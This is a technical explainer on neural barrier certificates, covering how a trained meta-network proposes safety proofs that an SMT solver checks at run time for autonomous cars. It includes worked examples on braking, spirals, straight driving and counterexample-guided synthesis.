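# Neural barrier certificates for checking the safety of autonomous vehicles and other control systems at run time

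## What a barrier certificate proves and why it is needed at run time

A barrier certificate is a mathematical function that proves a system can never reach a dangerous state. The system can be anything whose motion follows a known differential equation, such as a car, a drone or a chemical reactor. The function assigns each state a number, which is zero or less for possible starting states and above zero for dangerous ones. As the system moves, this number can never rise from zero or less to above zero. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) introduced the technique as a way to prove safety without solving the equations of motion.

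Engineers usually search for such a function before the system runs, and the search can take minutes. A self-driving car meets obstacles that nobody could list in advance, so it needs a new proof at run time, while it drives. In *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* (2024), Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues train a neural network ahead of time to produce a candidate certificate for the current situation. A separate program checks the candidate before the car acts on it.

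### States, trajectories and reach sets

Suppose a car is braking towards a van parked in its lane. The car's *state* at any instant, written x, consists of its gap to the van in metres and its speed in metres per second. The *dynamics*, dx/dt = f(x), are the rule by which the state changes. In this example, the gap shrinks at a rate equal to the speed, and the brakes reduce the speed by 5 metres per second every second until the car stops. A *trajectory* is the path of states that follows from one starting state. Under a standard condition on f (Lipschitz continuity, which limits how sharply f can change between neighbouring states), each starting state has exactly one trajectory.

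Sensors are imprecise, so a safety check has to begin from a range of states. Suppose the gap is between 29 and 31 metres and the speed is between 9 and 10 metres per second. These states form the *initial set*. The *unsafe set* contains every state with a gap of zero or less, and the *reach set* contains every state that trajectories from the initial set visit. In this example, school physics is enough to find the reach set. A car at speed v stops within v²/10 metres, which is at most 10 metres here, so the gap never falls below 19 metres and the car is safe.

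For most systems, nobody can write down the reach set exactly, so we use an *over-approximation*, a set that contains the whole reach set and possibly more. For the braking car, "gap of at least 15 metres, speed between 0 and 10" is one. It includes states that the car never visits, but it doesn't overlap the van, so it proves that the car is safe in the model. "Gap of at least −5 metres" also contains the reach set, but it overlaps the van, so it can't prove that the car is safe, even though it is. A method is *sound* if whatever it declares safe is safe in the model. Sound methods may raise false alarms of this kind, but they never miss a collision that the model allows. The guarantee applies only to the model. On ice, with brakes that manage only 1.5 metres per second squared, the same car needs up to 33 metres to stop.

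Simulation is the common alternative in industry, but it is not sound because an initial set contains infinitely many states and any batch of simulations covers only finitely many. Potomkin (2024), in *Scalable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrates this with simulated trajectories that all miss the unsafe set while one that nobody simulated enters it.

Computing an over-approximation directly is sound but takes a lot of computation. Abate and colleagues point out that, outside a restricted class of linear models, no algorithm can decide in every case which states a system reaches. They add that sound approximations either become very slow as the number of state variables grows or are so coarse that they produce too many false alarms to be useful. They also note that many of these methods have to integrate the differential equation, and closed-form solutions of nonlinear equations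 are rare. Sogokon, Ghorbal and colleagues (2018), in *Vector Barrier Certificates and Comparison Systems*, add that even a closed-form solution often contains functions such as exponentials and sines, and that arithmetic with these is undecidable.

### The three conditions

A barrier certificate avoids the solution altogether. It is a differentiable function B of the state that meets three conditions:

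1. B(x) ≤ 0 at every state in the initial set.
2. B(x) > 0 at every state in the unsafe set.
3. The Lie derivative of B is negative at every state where B(x) = 0.

The *Lie derivative* is the rate at which B changes as the state moves along its trajectory. By the chain rule, it equals the gradient of B multiplied by f, or the sum of (∂B/∂xᵢ)·fᵢ(x) over the state variables. Since the dynamics f give the velocity at each state, computing the Lie derivative requires only B and f, not the past or future trajectory.

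Suppose, for contradiction, that a trajectory starts in the initial set and later enters the unsafe set. B is at most zero at the start by the first condition and positive at the end by the second. B changes continuously along the trajectory, so there is a last moment before the end at which B equals zero, and B is positive from then until the end. Its rate of change at that moment therefore cannot be negative, but the third condition requires a negative rate wherever B is zero. So no trajectory from the initial set can enter the unsafe set, and the system is safe.

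The argument relies only on B being positive at the final state, not on that state being unsafe. Trajectories from the initial set therefore cannot reach any state with B > 0, so the set {B ≤ 0} contains the entire reach set. Abate and colleagues state this as a corollary and build on it: a certificate also gives an over-approximation of the reach set without solving the dynamics. The conditions do not involve time, so the conclusion holds forever or, if the conditions hold only within a bounded working region, for as long as the trajectory stays inside that region.

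The third condition requires the Lie derivative to be strictly negative where B = 0, because the weaker requirement printed by Prajna and Jadbabaie, that it be at most zero there, can certify an unsafe system. *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (Prajna, 2005) gives an example. A point moves along a line at constant speed, dx/dt = 1, starting at or below −1, and every position from 1 upwards is unsafe. The function B = x³ is negative on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set. Its Lie derivative, 3x², is zero at x = 0, the only place where B = 0. All three conditions therefore hold when the third is weakened, yet the point still moves into the unsafe set.

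Prajna's thesis uses the strict inequality. It also shows that the system is safe if the Lie derivative is at most zero at every state, not just on the boundary, because B can then never increase. Sogokon and colleagues later described the 2004 condition as unsound in degenerate cases. Some papers still use it, including *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020). Abate and colleagues use the strict inequality.

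### Where the idea came from

Control theorists had long used a similar device, the Lyapunov function, to prove stability. Named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, it resembles stored energy. If it keeps decreasing along every trajectory near a resting point, the system settles there, and this can be shown without solving the equations. In 1942 the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed that whether trajectories can stay inside a set depends only on the direction of motion at its boundary. Barrier certificates apply the same kind of reasoning to safety.

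Prajna first used barrier certificates to test whether a nonlinear model is consistent with measured data. The 2004 paper then applied them to safety and to *hybrid systems*, which switch between several modes of motion as a thermostat switches between heating and cooling. Each mode has its own function, and extra conditions prevent a switch from carrying the state across the barrier. Prajna's thesis reports an early application to a NASA life support system with six modes and ten continuous variables. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) extended the method to random disturbances, where the certificate gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching the unsafe set.

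One example in the thesis shows that a barrier certificate can prove safety where forward computation of trajectories cannot. The system has two variables and a cubic term, and the initial set is a disc that contains an unstable equilibrium. Trajectories that start close enough to the equilibrium can stay near it for arbitrarily long, so no forward computation over a finite time can cover the full course of every trajectory. A polynomial of degree four separates the initial disc from the unsafe disc and proves that no trajectory starting in the first ever reaches the second.

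### Two examples by hand

Two small linear systems, both of which Abate and colleagues use as test cases, show how the conditions work in practice. The first is

dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = −2y.

Suppose the initial set is the box where x and y both lie between 0.5 and 1, the unsafe set is x ≥ 1.5, and the candidate barrier is B = x² + y² − 2. The set {B ≤ 0} is a disc of radius √2, about 1.41.

On the box, x² + y² is largest at the corner (1, 1), where it equals 2, so B ≤ 0 and the first condition holds. On the unsafe set, x² is at least 2.25, so B is at least 0.25 and the second condition holds. The Lie derivative is 2x·(−x) + 2y·(−2y) = −2x² − 4y². On the circle B = 0, where x² + y² = 2, this equals −4 − 2y², which is at most −4, so the third condition holds. Therefore, no trajectory that starts in the box reaches x = 1.5.

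This system is simple enough to solve, so the over-approximation can be measured. The reach set has an area of exactly 0.5, while the disc has an area of 2π, or about 6.3. The extra area does not matter here, but it would if the unsafe set were x ≤ −1. The system would still be safe, because trajectories from the box never leave the positive quadrant, but the disc would overlap the unsafe set and B would fail the second condition. A different function, B = −x − 0.5, meets all three conditions for that unsafe set. The failure of one candidate therefore rules out only that candidate and does not show that the system is unsafe.

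The second system is

dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −0.2x − 0.2y.

Its trajectories all spiral in to the origin, like those of a weight on a damped spring with x as position and y as velocity. But no circle around the origin works as a barrier, because the spiral is elongated and trajectories can leave a circle before they come back into it. For B = x² + y² − c, the Lie derivative is 1.6xy − 0.4y². At the point (1, 1), which lies on the circle with c = 2, it equals 1.2, so the motion there points outwards. Every other circle around the origin also has points where this happens.

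An ellipse follows the spiral better. For B = 0.2x² + y² − c, the terms in xy cancel and the Lie derivative is −0.4y², which is never positive but is zero when y = 0. The ellipse crosses the line y = 0 at two points, where the trajectory is momentarily tangent to the boundary and the strict inequality fails. B still proves safety by Prajna's second route, because its Lie derivative is at most zero everywhere, but a program that tests the strict condition would reject it.

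Tilting the ellipse slightly repairs the fault. For B = 0.2x² + 0.1xy + y² − c the Lie derivative is

−0.02x² − 0.02xy − 0.3y² = −0.02·[(x + y/2)² + 14.75y²],

which is negative everywhere except at the origin, and for positive c the origin is not on the boundary. With the same initial box as before, c = 1.3 is the smallest value that satisfies the first condition. The resulting ellipse reaches as far as x ≈ 2.57, so it certifies the system against an unsafe set such as x ≥ 3. The trajectory from (1, 1) actually gets to about 2.12. An obstacle at 2.3 would therefore cause a false alarm.

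### Checking is easier than finding

Each check above took a few lines of algebra, but those lines don't show how the term 0.1xy was found. Any coefficient between 0 and about 0.38 would also work, while 0 and 0.5 both fail. A system can have many valid certificates, but they can make up a small part of the space of candidates.

Checking a candidate means determining whether any state violates the conditions for a fixed B. Finding one usually means choosing a *template*, such as a quadratic polynomial, and searching for coefficients for which no state violates the conditions. Each choice of coefficients needs its own check. A quadratic has six coefficients for a system with two state variables and ten for a system with three. Prajna and Jadbabaie warn that even proving that a given function meets the conditions is hard in general, and Abate and colleagues say only that it can be done efficiently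 in many cases.

Prajna's thesis proves that, under some technical conditions, every safe system has a barrier certificate, so the difficulty is usually in finding one. Abate (2025) calls this step the "practical crux" of the approach in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, a survey of certificates for many kinds of property.

The first general search method, from the 2004 paper, works for polynomial systems. It looks for coefficients that make a polynomial for each condition a sum of squares, and hence never negative. Numerical optimisers solve such problems well if the average of two valid certificates is always valid too. This holds when the Lie derivative must be at most zero everywhere, but not when that condition applies only where B = 0. The boundary condition allows more certificates, but the search for them must take repeated partial steps and may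 stall before finding one.

Rounding can also make a certificate invalid. In the first example, the circle passes exactly through the corner of the initial box, so an optimiser that returned 1.9999999 instead of 2 would have produced an invalid certificate. Sogokon and colleagues observe that numerical error leaves most certificates from such optimisers "subtly incorrect". Because the problem is still not fully solved, Panja and Platzer (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, convert the optimiser's output to exact fractions and then test it again.

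Finding and checking are such unequal tasks that it makes sense to use a different tool for each. The tool for finding can be a fast one that may be wrong, as long as the tool for checking is rigorous. The fast tool is a *feed-forward neural network*, a function built from layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes the list of numbers z from the previous layer, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of offsets b and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each entry, giving σ(Wz + b). Training adjusts the weights and offsets until the outputs are close to the right answers on a set of examples. After training, computing a new answer takes a small, fixed number of multiplications, but the answer is not guaranteed to be correct.

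A certificate can be checked rigorously with an *SMT solver* (satisfiability modulo theories), a program that determines whether any real numbers satisfy a given formula. The formula is the negation of the certificate's conditions, so it is satisfied by any state in the initial set with B > 0, any unsafe state with B ≤ 0, and any state with B = 0 and a Lie derivative of zero or more. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid for every state, not just sampled ones. Otherwise it may return a *counterexample*, a state where a condition fails, such as (1, 1) for the circle in the second system. It may also run out of time without an answer.

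### Why the proof has to wait for the road

A certificate applies only to the initial set, unsafe set and rule of motion for which it was found. The unsafe set changes when a van pulls out, and the rule of motion, f, changes when the controller chooses a different steering angle. In either case, the old certificate does not prove safety for the new problem.

Proving safety before departure for every possible arrangement of obstacles is not feasible. If each obstacle is a rectangle aligned with the road, four numbers fix its position and size, so five obstacles take twenty numbers. With only ten possible values for each number, there are 10²⁰ arrangements, not counting the possible states of the car itself. A single proof for all arrangements would treat every place where an obstacle might stand as unsafe. On an ordinary road that includes the whole lane, so no safe place is left and no certificate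 exists.

Searching for a certificate from scratch while the car drives is too slow to rely on. When Abate and colleagues gave problems from a simulated car directly to FOSSIL, a program that searches for certificates and proves them correct, it met the two-second deadline in only 78% of cases. They therefore use FOSSIL before the car drives to produce certificates for thousands of sample problems, and train a network to map a problem's description to the coefficients of its certificate. They call this network the *meta-network*, or MetaNN, because its output is a function.

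A *base controller*, used for normal driving, chooses the car's next action for a short stretch of time. The meta-network returns a candidate certificate for that action, and an SMT solver checks it against the obstacles present. The guarantee depends only on this check. A badly trained network would produce more certificates that fail and so interrupt the drive more often, but a sound solver would still reject any invalid certificate. If the check succeeds, the car carries out the action. If it fails, a *fallback controller* chooses a different action, which goes through the same check. If the solver cannot certify that action either, the car stops.

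## Stating the problem the vehicle must solve at each step

Before the meta-network can propose a certificate, the vehicle has to express its situation as a safety problem. It must specify an initial set, an unsafe set, a *horizon* (the length of time the guarantee should cover) and a *working region* (a bounded part of the state space in which the certificate's conditions must hold). The solver tests a certificate only against these choices. If the initial set leaves out the car's true position, or the unsafe set leaves out a cyclist, a correct proof does not show that the car is safe.

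Abate and colleagues describe the car by its position (x, y) in metres and its heading θ, the angle between its direction of travel and the x-axis. Its dynamics are

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = ω,

where v is the speed and ω is the turn rate. A controller chooses v and ω, and in the examples below both stay fixed for one step. Each step lasts two seconds, so a simulated drive of 20 seconds consists of ten separate safety problems.

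### The initial set

The initial set is a box that must contain the car's true state when the certified action begins. It is larger than a single point because sensing has some error and the car keeps moving during the check. Abate and colleagues report check times between about 0.03 and 0.7 seconds, depending on what the times include. At 10 m/s, the car travels about 0.3 to 7 metres in that time.

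The vehicle can stretch the box by that distance, or it can predict where it will be when the check ends and place the box there, so that the box only has to cover the prediction error. The published implementation does something similar between steps by simulating a trajectory from the centre of the current box, centring the next box on the final state and enlarging it to allow for sensing error. Abate and colleagues remark that any other trajectory would work equally well without affecting soundness, but this is true only if the enlarged box still contains the real car. With a heading error of 0.05 radians (about three degrees), the car can end up a metre to either side after 20 metres, so the enlargement has to cover that metre unless a new measurement rules it out.

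### The unsafe set

For stationary obstacles, the unsafe set is a union of rectangles on the road. The model represents the car as a point, so each rectangle must be enlarged to allow for the car's size. For a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, adding 2.5 metres on every side is enough for any heading. Abate and colleagues also allow for uncertainty in the obstacle's position by enlarging the initial box, which works because only the distance between the car and the obstacle matters.

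Moving obstacles are harder to handle than static ones because the function B(x) does not depend on time, so the unsafe set cannot change during the step. The vehicle therefore has to treat the whole region that a moving obstacle could sweep over during the horizon as unsafe. Abate and colleagues write that their method can in principle handle moving obstacles, but they tested it only with static boxes.

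Control engineers can compute the region an obstacle could occupy over time. In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, Koschi and Althoff (2020) start from a limit on acceleration. If an object can accelerate at up to a in any direction, then after t seconds it lies within ½at² of the place it would have reached at constant velocity. Their default limit for pedestrians is 1 m/s², so a pedestrian who is standing still could be anywhere within 2 metres after two seconds. For motor vehicles the limit is 8 m/s², which gives a radius of 16 metres over the same time. To shrink this region, Koschi and Althoff compute further sets from other constraints, such as speed limits, lane boundaries, turning circles and a ban on reversing. Each set contains every behaviour that the rules allow, so their intersection does too. The software covers whole intervals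 of time, because sets computed only for separate instants could miss a collision between them.

It also adds "phantom" road users at the edges of the area the sensors can see, so that the unsafe set includes, for example, a cyclist who might be hidden behind a parked van.

The result is only as reliable as the assumed limits. In March 2019 Koschi and Althoff ran the prediction in a BMW on four drives over a 17-kilometre route near Munich. When a road user broke a limit, the software replaced the limit with the observed value plus a margin, or dropped the rule. It raised the acceleration limit for 6.9% of pedestrians but only 0.03% of motor vehicles, and raised the pedestrian speed limit of 2 m/s for 5.8% of pedestrians. For cyclists, it changed or dropped the rule about staying in permitted lanes in 31% of cases. Koschi and Althoff attribute most violations to poor measurements or gaps in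 the map rather than to reckless behaviour, but a guarantee based on the limits fails whatever the cause. Computing a two-second prediction took 9.86 milliseconds on average.

Large sets also leave less room to drive. *FloCOS* (Dong, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 1,000 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo, the robotaxi company. It compared the rule-based method, adapted to the paper's own test, with a neural network trained to predict smaller sets. Over two seconds, the rule-based sets averaged 8.59 times the area of the vehicle and contained it throughout in only 83.3% of scenes. A simulated car that had to avoid these sets completed 3.1% of its manoeuvres. The learned sets averaged 3.10 times the vehicle's area, contained it throughout in 99.3% of scenes and let the car complete 85.6% of its manoeuvres.

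Rule-based prediction did much worse here than in the test near Munich, where Koschi and Althoff failed to find a safe trajectory in only a few situations. The two tests used different planners and different traffic, and Dong and colleagues ran an adaptation of the original tool, so the 3.1% does not measure the original's performance. The learned sets missed the vehicle in 0.7% of scenes and come with no proof, so a certificate built on them would inherit that error. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) takes an approach between these two, estimating an obstacle's likely control actions from its recent motion without prior training.

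A certificate B(x) that does not depend on time needs even larger sets than these planners do. The planners compare the car's position at each moment with the space that the obstacle could occupy at that moment, whereas B(x) needs the union of these spaces over the whole horizon. Suppose the car follows another car 15 metres ahead, and both drive at 10 m/s. Over two seconds, the leading car sweeps the lane from 15 metres onwards. The car behind travels 20 metres, so it enters the swept area, but only after the leading car has left that part of the lane. No certificate B(x) can exist for this problem, even though the gap never shrinks.

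### Why the guarantee is finite

The standard theorem on barrier certificates, stated for example in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023), guarantees safety for unlimited time because the set {B ≤ 0} is *invariant*, meaning no trajectory that starts inside it ever leaves. A car with constant speed and turn rate has no bounded invariant set.

If ω is zero, the car drives in a straight line and eventually leaves any bounded area. Otherwise, it drives in a circle of radius v/|ω|. At 10 m/s and 0.125 radians per second, the highest values that Abate and colleagues used in training, the radius is 80 metres and one lap takes about 50 seconds. The car's position on the circle stays bounded, but its heading, θ₀ + ωt, grows without limit, so the full state (x, y, θ) still leaves every bounded set.

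If θ and θ + 2π count as the same heading, the circle is a bounded invariant set. A polynomial template cannot easily use this fact, because a polynomial in θ generally takes different values at those two headings. A proof that the car can circle forever also doesn't help it follow a road.

An ellipsoid, the usual shape of {B ≤ 0} for a quadratic template, therefore cannot satisfy the conditions everywhere for this car. An unbounded shape can, but it would have to avoid every obstacle along its whole length. Abate and colleagues instead require the conditions to hold only inside a working region.

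### The working-region theorem

Let X_b be the working region, and let it contain the initial set. Suppose that a function B meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 at every state in the initial set.
2. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state inside X_b.
3. The Lie derivative of B is negative at every state inside X_b where B(x) = 0.

Then a trajectory from the initial set stays in the part of X_b where B ≤ 0 until it leaves X_b, so it reaches no unsafe state before leaving.

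Potomkin proves this by following each trajectory up to τ, the first time it leaves the region (τ is infinite if it never leaves). If a trajectory never leaves, the region can be treated as the whole state space, and the ordinary theorem applies. If a trajectory does leave, the state is inside the region at every moment before τ, so all three conditions hold and, by the same argument, B stays at or below zero until τ.

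The theorem gives no guarantee after τ, and an obstacle may stand just outside the region. If the region contains no unsafe states, the constant function B = −1 meets all three conditions, because it is never positive and never zero. This certificate is valid but adds no information, and safety depends entirely on whether the car stays in the region.

Potomkin writes that a car should stop if it leaves the region within the horizon. By then the guarantee has lapsed, so nothing proves that the car can stop safely. A guarantee for the full two seconds needs a separate proof that the car stays in the region for that long.

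### How the simulation engine builds the region

To construct the region, the software first simulates trajectories from every corner of the initial box (eight corners for a car with three state variables) and from random points inside it. It then takes the convex hull of the trajectories, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all, and encloses it in an octagon. In two dimensions, the octagon is a polygon with horizontal, vertical and diagonal sides. Finally, the software enlarges the octagon by a factor ε, and enlarges it again if the search for a certificate fails.

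The paper and Potomkin's thesis define the method's working region slightly differently. The paper uses the octagon, while the thesis uses a box around the convex hull and treats the octagon as the boundary of the unsafe set when the user has not supplied one. Potomkin adds that stable systems, whose trajectories settle down, can use an unbounded region.

None of these steps proves that the car stays inside, because the simulations cover only finitely many of its possible trajectories. Simulating only from the corners of the initial box can miss the extreme case. Suppose the car drives straight at 10 m/s for two seconds with a heading between −0.05 and 0.05 radians. At every corner the heading is at one of these limits, so the car moves forward by 20 cos 0.05, or 19.975 metres. A car with a heading of zero moves forward by 20 metres, which is 2.5 centimetres farther. If the heading could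 vary by 0.5 radians either way, the difference would be 2.4 metres. Adding random starting points inside the box will usually reduce the error, and the enlargement may cover the rest.

A bound on speed can close this gap. A car that never exceeds 10 m/s cannot get more than 20 metres from its starting point in two seconds. If the region contains every point within that distance of the initial box, the car cannot leave the region before the two-second horizon ends, so the theorem covers the full horizon. The region must also contain every heading the car could reach in that time, and a bound on the turn rate limits those headings in the same way.

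A region based on speed alone has the drawback of being large. If the initial box is two metres square, the region is 42 metres square, and the certificate has to account for every obstacle in it, including those behind the car. Bounds on each direction of motion give a smaller region. If the car's heading stays within 0.05 radians of straight ahead, it never moves backwards and drifts sideways at no more than 10 sin 0.05, or about 0.5 m/s. It therefore stays within a strip 22 metres long and 4 metres wide.

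### A car driving straight

A car driving straight is simple enough to check by hand. Let v = 10 and ω = 0, with a horizon of two seconds and an initial position satisfying |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1. Suppose first that the heading is exactly zero, so the car moves parallel to the x-axis and gets no further than x = 21. Barriers on both sides of the road occupy |y| ≥ 2 for x between 15 and 21, with the size of the car already included. The working region is −1 ≤ x ≤ 21 and |y| ≤ 3, which the car cannot leave within two seconds.

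The function B = y² − 1 would be a natural candidate, but y never changes, so its Lie derivative is zero and the strict inequality fails. A small slope in x repairs this:

B = y² − 1.1 − 0.1x.

On the initial box, B is largest at the rear corners (x = −1, y = ±1), where it equals zero. On the barriers, y² is at least 4 and x is at most 21, so B is at least 4 − 1.1 − 2.1 = 0.8. The Lie derivative is −0.1 × 10 = −1 everywhere. All three conditions hold, so the car is safe for two seconds.

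The set {B ≤ 0} is the inside of a parabola that opens in the direction of travel, reaching |y| ≈ 1.79 at x = 21 and |y| = 2 at x = 29. B is a valid certificate inside the working region. If the barriers ran the whole length of the road, B would fail as a certificate for unlimited time, even though the car would never touch them.

Now suppose that the heading is uncertain by 0.05 radians either way, and add this range to the initial set and the working region. The Lie derivative of B becomes

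20y sin θ − cos θ.

At y = 1.5 and θ = 0.05 this is about 0.5, so the car can cross the parabola outwards and the certificate fails. A steeper slope widens the parabola faster than the car can drift:

B = y² − 1.3 − 0.3x.

This function is again zero at the rear corners of the initial box and at most zero elsewhere in the box. Its Lie derivative is 20y sin θ − 3 cos θ. On the part of the curve B = 0 within the region, |y| is at most about 2.76 and the Lie derivative is at most 2.76 − 3.00 = −0.24, so the third condition holds.

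However, the wider parabola takes up more of the road. If the barriers are moved out to |y| ≥ 2.5, over the same stretch from x = 15 to x = 21, then at x = 21 and y = 2.5, B equals 6.25 − 1.3 − 6.3 = −1.35. The second condition fails, so the solver rejects the certificate. This rejection is a false alarm, because the car starts no further out than |y| = 1 and drifts by at most one metre, so it never gets beyond about |y| = 2.

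Changing the slope does not help. For functions of the form y² − c − sx, the third condition needs s to be at least about 0.26, while clearing the barriers needs s to be below about 0.24. A quadratic template also allows a term in x², though, and with it we can write

B = y² − (1.06 + 0.06x)².

Inside the region, the boundary of {B ≤ 0} is now a pair of straight lines. They start at |y| = 1 when x = −1, and each moves outward by 0.06 metres per metre of road, while the car drifts by at most about 0.05 metres over the same distance. At x = 21 the lines reach |y| = 2.32, which clears the barriers. The false alarm therefore came from one choice of coefficients, and a better-trained meta-network could avoid it without a larger template.

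### Where time enters

In their abstract, Abate and colleagues describe certificates that depend on the initial set, the unsafe sets and the time horizon. In their implementation, the horizon determines how long the simulations run, and so how far the working region extends, but it is not an input to the certificate. In the straight-driving example, the horizon appears only as the limit x ≤ 21. This limit matters because the third condition for y² − 1.3 − 0.3x fails beyond x ≈ 25.6, which a car starting at the front of the box reaches after about 2.5 seconds. A longer horizon would therefore need a different certificate.

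The alternative is to put time into the function itself. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Converse Barrier Certificates for Finite-time Safety Verification of Continuous-time Perturbed Deterministic Systems*, study functions B(t, x) over a horizon from 0 to T. Their conditions, which also allow for bounded disturbances, are:

1. B(0, x) < 0 at every state in the initial set.
2. B(t, x) ≥ 0 on the boundary of the safe set, at every time up to T.
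3. The total rate of change, ∂B/∂t plus the Lie derivative, is at most zero throughout the safe set, at every time up to T.

B then starts below zero and never rises, so the trajectory cannot reach the boundary before T.

Li and colleagues prove that such a function exists exactly when the system is safe over the horizon, provided that the initial set is closed and bounded and the safe set is open and bounded. They take a function h that is negative inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and define V at each state and time as the largest value h takes on the rest of the trajectory up to T, under the worst disturbance. V is negative on the whole initial set exactly when the system is safe, and it never rises along a trajectory, because the remaining part only gets shorter. V may not have a derivative everywhere, so they replace it with a smooth function close to it. The small approximation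 error does not break the conditions, because V is below zero by some fixed margin on the initial set.

This theorem has no version that covers unlimited time for the car. If the car satisfied the version of the conditions without t, it would stay in a bounded safe set forever, which it cannot do.

In the straight-driving example with an uncertain heading, a time-dependent certificate can be very simple. For a barrier on the left at y ≥ 2.05, take

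B = y − 1.01 − 0.5t.

At the start, y is at most 1 and B is at most −0.01. The sideways speed is at most 0.4998 m/s, so B never rises. On the barrier, B is at least 2.05 − 1.01 − 1 = 0.04 for the whole two seconds. The mirror image of B covers the right-hand side. This barrier is only five centimetres beyond the car's true limit. The corresponding straight-line certificate in x and y does not include elapsed time, so it must allow for a car that started at the back of the box and took 2.2 seconds to reach x = 21. It therefore works only for barriers at |y| ≈ 2.10 or farther out.

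A state-only function can also use a fixed horizon T, as in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025). One way is to let B rise, but too slowly to get from its highest value on the initial set to its lowest value on the unsafe set within T. In the example, B = y would have to rise from 1 to 2.05 in two seconds, or at 0.525 m/s. The car drifts more slowly than that, so it is safe over those two seconds.

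Adding time as a variable lets the unsafe set move, but it makes the search and the check larger. A quadratic in x, y and θ has 10 coefficients, and adding t raises the number to 15. For the leading car 15 metres ahead, the function B = x − 1.1 − 10t starts below zero and never rises, because the following car's speed is 10 m/s. B is also positive wherever the leading car could be, so it proves safety for a problem that has no certificate in x alone.

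The proof still holds if the leading car brakes at 8 m/s². That car stops after 1.25 seconds at x = 21.25, and the following car is at x = 21 or less when the two seconds end. But the following car is still travelling at 10 m/s, so if it is at x = 21, it hits the leading car 0.025 seconds later, just after the two-second horizon for which the certificate is correct.

For this reason, Koschi and Althoff require each planned motion to end in a state that is safe forever. In car park tests, they added a braking phase to each trajectory so that the car came to rest within the 1.6-second planning horizon. For the road drives, they planned trajectories that ended at a standstill within three seconds or, when the car was going too fast to stop in that time, at a safe distance from other traffic. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model chooses driving manoeuvres, and for each choice the system also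 computes a fail-safe manoeuvre that ends in such a state.

Abate and colleagues' conditions place no requirement on the state at the end of a step. A vehicle could add one by certifying the next action together with a full stop after it. At the braking rate of 5 m/s² used in the earlier example, stopping from 10 m/s takes another two seconds and 10 metres, so the working region and the swept obstacles would have to grow to cover that extra time and distance.

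## Producing certified examples offline

To train the meta-network for the car, Abate and colleagues used FOSSIL to produce 5,414 valid certificates. The offline stage took ten hours on an ordinary laptop, including 20 minutes to train the network, so each certificate took six to seven seconds to produce on average.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

FOSSIL's method is *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*. A *learner* proposes a function that meets the barrier conditions at a finite number of sample states, and a *verifier*, which is an SMT solver, searches the whole region for a state where the function fails. Peruffo and colleagues set out the loop for barrier certificates:

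1. Draw random states from the initial set, the unsafe set and the rest of the region. In their tests, 500 or 1,000 were enough.
2. Train a small neural network B to meet the three conditions at these states.
3. Write B out as a formula and ask the solver for a state that violates a condition.
4. If the solver proves that there is none, stop, because B is a certificate. If it returns a counterexample, add that state to the samples and go back to step 2.

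The small network in this loop is the certificate itself, not the meta-network: it takes a state and returns the number B(x).

Training minimises a *loss*, a number that measures how badly B violates the conditions at the samples. The simplest loss adds up B wherever it is positive on the initial set, −B wherever B is negative on the unsafe set, and the Lie derivative wherever it is positive and B = 0. Peruffo and colleagues found that this loss works poorly because a random sample almost never lands exactly on B = 0, so they count samples in a belt around it. In their experiments, the belt included every sample with B above −0.1.

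The terms for the initial and unsafe sets vanish as soon as B has the right sign at every sample, so training stops with B barely negative on the initial set, and the solver easily finds a violation between samples. Peruffo and colleagues therefore add a small reward for pushing B further in the right direction, and cap it so that training cannot keep improving one condition at the expense of the others. With a penalty on the Lie derivative, training could also lower the loss by moving the belt to a place with no samples, so they replaced the penalty with a reward for each sample in the belt that has a negative Lie derivative.

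The solver checks the conditions on the initial and unsafe sets first, and checks the Lie derivative condition, which is the hardest, only if both pass. A single counterexample provides little information, so the software samples random points around it and moves each one in the direction that increases the violation.

The damped spring from the first section, dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −0.2x − 0.2y, is small enough to run the loop by hand. The initial set is again the box with x and y between 0.5 and 1, and the unsafe set is x ≥ 3. For the template B = px² + qxy + y² − c, the Lie derivative is

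−0.2q·x² + (2p − 0.2q − 0.4)·xy + (q − 0.4)·y².

In each round, let c = 1 + p + q, the smallest value that satisfies the first condition. The second condition holds in every round, so only the Lie derivative matters.

| Round | p | q | c | Counterexample | Lie derivative there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | (1, 1) | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.3 | (1.87, 0.5) | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 | (2.45, 0) | 0 |
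| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | none | |

The first candidate is a circle. At the first counterexample, (1, 1), the Lie derivative is negative only if 2p + 0.6q is less than 0.8, and p = 0.3 satisfies this. After the second counterexample, p drops to 0.2. At the third, y is zero and the Lie derivative is −0.2q·x², so q must be positive. The fourth candidate, found after these three counterexamples, is the tilted ellipse from the first section, including its 0.1xy term.

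The output is sound because the loop stops successfully only when the solver has proved that no violation exists. However, nothing guarantees that the loop will finish. The template may contain no certificate, training may stall, or the solver may run out of time.

The loop can also run forever when a certificate does exist. Suppose dx/dt = −1, the initial set is x ≤ 1, the unsafe set is x > 1 and the template is B = x − c. Only c = 1 works. If the learner tries c = 1.1, the solver might return the unsafe state 1.05, where B is negative. The learner then tries the midpoint between 1 and 1.05, which is 1.025, and the solver returns 1.0125. The candidates approach 1 but never reach it.

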